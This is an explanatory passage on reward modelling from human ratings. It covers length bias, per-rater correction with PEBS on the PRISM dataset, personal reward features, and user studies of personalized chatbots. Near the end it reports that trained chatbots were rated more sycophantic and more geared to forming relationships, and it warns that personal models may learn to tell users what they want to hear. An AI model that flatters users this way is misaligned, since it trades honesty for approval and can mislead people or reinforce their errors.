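Length may be worth rewarding if longer answers are more informative. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned about people's choices was connected with length, although balancing may also have left it with less data.

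The edited pairs help explain this. Arena's voters tended to choose longer replies, but people who compared two versions of the same reply chose the longer one only a third of the time. Raters seem to like the information that usually comes with length, but dislike padding. If so, a reward model that scores length itself is making an error that its raters did not make.

The preference for lists, by contrast, looks real, because people still preferred the structured version when the content was supposed to be the same. However, the participants had all passed a test for AI labelling work, and the study used short questions and took only a few minutes. People who do such work may like replies that are easy to check, while someone reading to learn may prefer an explanation in prose. Testing readers on the content afterwards would show whether lists help them.

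Replies that confirm false beliefs can already be judged by a standard outside the raters' preferences. For example, a reply that confirmed a wrong dose of medicine would be wrong even if every rater preferred it.

Even a real preference for a feature can be a poor guide to how often a policy should use it. If 65% of people prefer a list and 35% prefer prose, a policy that uses lists nearly every time serves the 35% badly. Raters also judge one pair of replies at a time, so their comparisons cannot show that someone who likes a compliment in one reply may find it irritating in the fiftieth.

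## PRISM: correcting a reward model rater by rater

A developer who wants to give lists to the people who like them and prose to everyone else has to know which rater made which choice. PRISM makes this possible by giving every rater a persistent ID. Researchers have used these IDs to correct reward models for individual raters.

### What PRISM records

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with chatbots and rate the replies. Participants first described their background and how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then held about six conversations on subjects of their choice. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The participant continued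 with the highest-rated model and rated two new replies from it at each turn.

PRISM contains 68,371 ratings. Raj, who uses these data in the correction method PEBS, reports that no rater gave more than 144. The effective number of raters is therefore at least 470, compared with at most 31 for Anthropic's early data.

Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply, and they acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than simple choices are. The codes help by showing how each person usually uses the slider.

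PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two people rated the same reply, unlike in the diving records, where judges scored the same dives. Correcting for severity therefore requires some other estimate of how good each reply was, and PEBS takes it from a reward model.

### Fitting a line for each rater

PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj first trained one reward model on about 21,000 pairs of replies from many raters together. It correctly predicted 64% of the choices of raters it had not trained on. PEBS then fits a separate line for each rater:

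rating = a · r + b + error

Here r is the reward model's score for the reply. The slope a is how many slider points this rater's rating rises for each point of reward, so it is small for people who only use the middle of the slider. The offset b is the rating this rater gives to a reply with a reward of zero, and it corresponds to severity.

A line based on a handful of ratings is unreliable. In the last step, PEBS therefore applies shrinkage, which pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average of all raters:

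corrected value = ω · rater's own value + (1 − ω) · average value, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true values among raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. To find τ², PEBS takes the variance of the fitted values and subtracts the average V, because errors in the estimates make raters look more different than they are.

The formula for ω minimises the expected squared error, which is

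ω² · V + (1 − ω)² · τ²

The first term comes from relying on a noisy estimate, and the second from ignoring part of a real difference. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and each rater's own ratings have a standard deviation of 20. For a rater with n ratings, V is then 400/n. The table shows what happens to a rater whose ratings average 12 points too low.

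| Ratings | Weight ω | Points low after shrinkage | Squared error, no correction | Squared error, own average | Squared error, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 11.3 | 100 | 6 | 6 |

With four ratings, correcting by the rater's full average is no better than not correcting at all, but correcting by half of it halves the expected error. The example is close to the PRISM data, where Raj estimates a standard deviation of 10.8 for the offsets and 23.5 for the remaining error. A rater with 49 ratings, which is about the average number, therefore gets a weight of roughly 0.91.

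However, the reward model is a poor substitute for shared items. It is trained only on comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so its scores are of little use for judging whether the replies to one prompt are better than those to another. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's raters gave lower scores to refusals. A rater who asks controversial questions and mostly gets refusals may therefore look harsh.

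### How much the correction helped

Raj tested the lines on ratings that had not been used to fit them.

| Method | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Compared with one line for everyone, PEBS reduces the error by 8.6% and the squared error by about a sixth. Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater a separate line. Shrinkage adds little on average because most raters gave dozens of ratings, but it matters for those who gave few. With shrinkage, separate lines beat the common line from five ratings per person, while without it they need 20 to match the common line. At around three ratings per person, shrinkage does worse than the common line. This is probably because PEBS has to estimate the variances,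 since with known variances shrinkage could not do worse on average.

The gain is smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.6% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and predicted later ones, and 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations for testing. Part of what looks like a rater's severity therefore seems to come from the conversation. A fixed line also can't account for a rater whose standards change with fatigue or strain, the kind of change that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned about.

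Predictions became less accurate for 28% of raters. Shrinkage most affects people who gave few ratings, so it treats an unusual person among them as nearly average. Raj recommends checking what happens to minority raters before relying on the results.

Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the replies. PEBS therefore mostly corrects for some people giving higher ratings than others, which is useful but doesn't require a reward model.

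Demographics could not replace a rater's own past ratings. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or English fluency explained the slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variance.

### Failures and related results

Raj is the sole author of PEBS and presented it at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, so it matters whether the results hold elsewhere. The correction also reduced the error on the harm ratings in PluriHarms by 9.7%. On PRISM, it worked with three reward models, including one based on Llama.

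The correction failed badly for two reward models in another test, with HelpSteer2. This dataset does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities of a reply, such as coherence and verbosity, as if each were a rater. When the reward models had trained only on coherence, the correction reduced the error in predicted coherence by 42% for Phi-3 but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. Those last two models, which Raj groups in the Llama family, gave most replies similar scores, and a slope fitted to scores that hardly vary can be far off. When the same two models had trained on verbosity instead, the correction reduced their error by more than 40%. A team should therefore check the spread of its reward model's scores before fitting any lines.

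Raj also reports a better result from a competing method, *P-GenRM* (2026), which sorts users into learned types and predicts ratings from the type. In the test that left out whole conversations, it reduced the error by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for PEBS, but it needs more computing for each prediction.

### Why the predicted winners stay the same

PEBS predicted the winner correctly in 68.34% of pairs, exactly as often as the common line did. It could hardly have done otherwise. For two replies A and B from the same rater,

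(a · r_A + b) − (a · r_B + b) = a · (r_A − r_B)

The offset cancels, and if the slope is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so the same reply still scores higher. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this did not change the overall accuracy.

The slope does change how confident a prediction is. Doubling it raises a predicted 73% chance of winning to 88%. The average Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%, although the loss on a typical pair hardly changed.

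The same algebra limits what PEBS can do for a policy. Adding an offset to every reward does not change the best policy, and multiplying every reward by a slope of 2 has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. In a training test, Raj found that a policy trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting model reached 1, while one trained on corrected rewards did not. Showing that correcting individual raters made the difference would also require testing a policy trained on uncorrected rewards with a different KL penalty.

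In another experiment, Raj relabelled the preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them, which raised accuracy on unfamiliar raters by 9 to 13 percentage points. But the correction doesn't change which response in a pair scores higher for any one rater, so the gain may come from replacing people's inconsistent choices with a reward model's consistent ones.

### From errors to tastes

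Raj traces rater models back to a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. Their method combines answers from several observers when the correct answers are unknown. It guesses the correct answers, uses the guess to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of error, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. The final answers give more weight to reliable observers. On a yes-or-no question, one observer who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

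This works well for questions such as whether a reply contains a factual error. But it assumes that every item has one right answer. If most raters prefer lists, the method treats someone who prefers prose as an observer who makes many errors.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, model such differences as tastes instead. Their reward model gives each reply several scores, called reward features, and each person h has a set of weights for combining them:

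r_h(x, y) = φ₁(x, y) · w_h1 + φ₂(x, y) · w_h2 + … + φ_d(x, y) · w_hd

Suppose reply A scores 2 for detail and 0 for list format, and reply B scores 1 for each. A person with weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for lists scores A at 2 and B at 1.5, so they prefer A. Someone with the weights reversed scores A at 1 and B at 1.5, so they prefer B. Adjusting the scores with a positive slope and an offset can never change which reply wins.

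The program learns the features and each rater's weights together from the raters' choices, so nobody has to name the features in advance. This training requires a rater code on every label. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes a few dozen comparisons.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a reward model's average loss on its training labels can be from its loss on new people. With m raters who give n labels each, the bound depends on

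(1/m) · (variance within raters / n + variance between raters)

More labels per rater reduce only the first part. If the two variances are equal and a team can afford 10,000 labels, the expression is about 50 times smaller with 10,000 raters giving one label each than with 100 raters giving 100 each. But a team that wants to learn individual weights also needs enough labels from each rater.

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues invented raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. Adjusting only the last layer of a reward model trained without rater codes did not help either, which suggests that the codes matter during training, not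 only when the model adapts to a user.

The experiment with invented raters favours the method, because those raters chose by the same kind of weighted sum that the method assumes. In a second experiment, eight or ten existing reward models acted as the raters, and the method matched or beat a single shared model in most cases. Barreto and colleagues removed the examples on which the raters mostly agreed, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary comparisons.

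### Personal reward models and real people

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly the same formula on PRISM. The formula predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a single shared model. For 40 of the workers who compared summaries for OpenAI, the gain was only 2.8 percentage points.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with other personal methods. On contested pairs from PRISM, an ordinary shared reward model was right 62–64% of the time, compared with 54–58% for three personal ones. Bose and colleagues had trained only the last layer of an existing reward model, while Ryan and colleagues also trained the earlier layers. Personal weights may add less when the shared model is better.

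The best evidence comes from people who used the resulting chatbots. In 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of PRISM's participants back to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which (*PRISM-X*, 2026). The first was trained on everyone's PRISM choices together. The second also learned a personal code for each participant, built from a shared set of components much as reward features are. The third was the unmodified Llama model, and the fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

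| Chatbot | Share of first replies chosen as best | Average rating compared with unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. Personalized training added 1.5 points out of 100, which is small but statistically significant. PRISM has few choices from each person, so a company with hundreds from each might gain more from personalized training. Ryan and colleagues found in a test on Arena data that each additional comparison from a user raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

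Neither kind of training removed the habits that raters share. The two trained chatbots wrote longer replies than the unmodified one, and an AI rater scored their replies as more sycophantic and more geared towards forming a relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with these traits, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length.

Simulated users are a weak substitute for such a test. When GPT-4o played each participant and read the same four conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. This is a problem for *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which had to add simulated choices to PRISM because its method needs many people to judge the same replies.

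### Whose preferences the model should follow

Learning a rater's unusual taste is an error if the model is meant for other people, but correct if it is meant for that rater. Whom a developer should build the model for can't be settled by any correction.

One answer is to follow the average. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward model should predict what share of users would prefer each reply. They asked a language model for ten judgements of each pair of replies and trained the reward model to score the two replies further apart when the judgements agreed. On prompts with several good answers, this raised the reward model's correlation with people's estimates of public opinion from 0.57 to 0.63. They acknowledge that giving everyone equal weight can still let a majority override minority views.

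Developers who choose the average must also decide whether to average over labels, as ordinary training does, or over people. With a weight for each rater's taste, they can count every person once. In the earlier example of 500 raters, where 20 people supplied 80% of the labels, the learned taste for lists typically differed from the population's by 0.18 points. If the other 480 raters each made ten comparisons between a list and prose, averaging over people would reduce this error to about 0.05, even though ten labels give only a rough estimate of one person's taste.

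Another answer is to protect groups. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and a developer must choose between two models.

| Model | Satisfied in the large group | Satisfied in the small group | Average over people | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 68% | 65% |

Model A has the higher average across people, but model B wins if the developer counts both groups equally or tries to do as well as possible for the less satisfied group. PRISM contains a similar conflict. In its US sample, the models that 100 white participants rated highest tended to suit the whole population better than those chosen by a representative 100, but they suited non-white participants worse. The result of any rule based on groups depends on how the developer defines them.

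The remaining answer is to give each user a personal model. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. A single model can disappoint the 49% every time, or alternate between the replies and disappoint everyone about half of the time. Personal models could satisfy everyone. Reward models trained for general use don't yet predict individual preferences well. Raj reports that the best one was right 75.9% of the time on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability.

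PRISM offers some support for this argument, because no model was the favourite of more than 45% of US participants. But participants chose among up to four replies at a time, and each model's replies vary in quality, so even people with identical tastes would not always pick the same model.

Personal models also carry risks. Ryan and colleagues warn that these models could become more sycophantic by learning what each user wants to hear, and might reinforce extreme views. People care how a company learns their preferences, too. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of asking users for their preferences at 74 out of 100, and of inferring them from behaviour or background at 52.

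The three answers can be combined. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add features such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could fix the weights of those features for everyone and let each user's choices determine the weights for length, format and tone. Agreement with the user would be hard to assign to either group, because it is a matter of tone when the user is right and of accuracy when the user is wrong.
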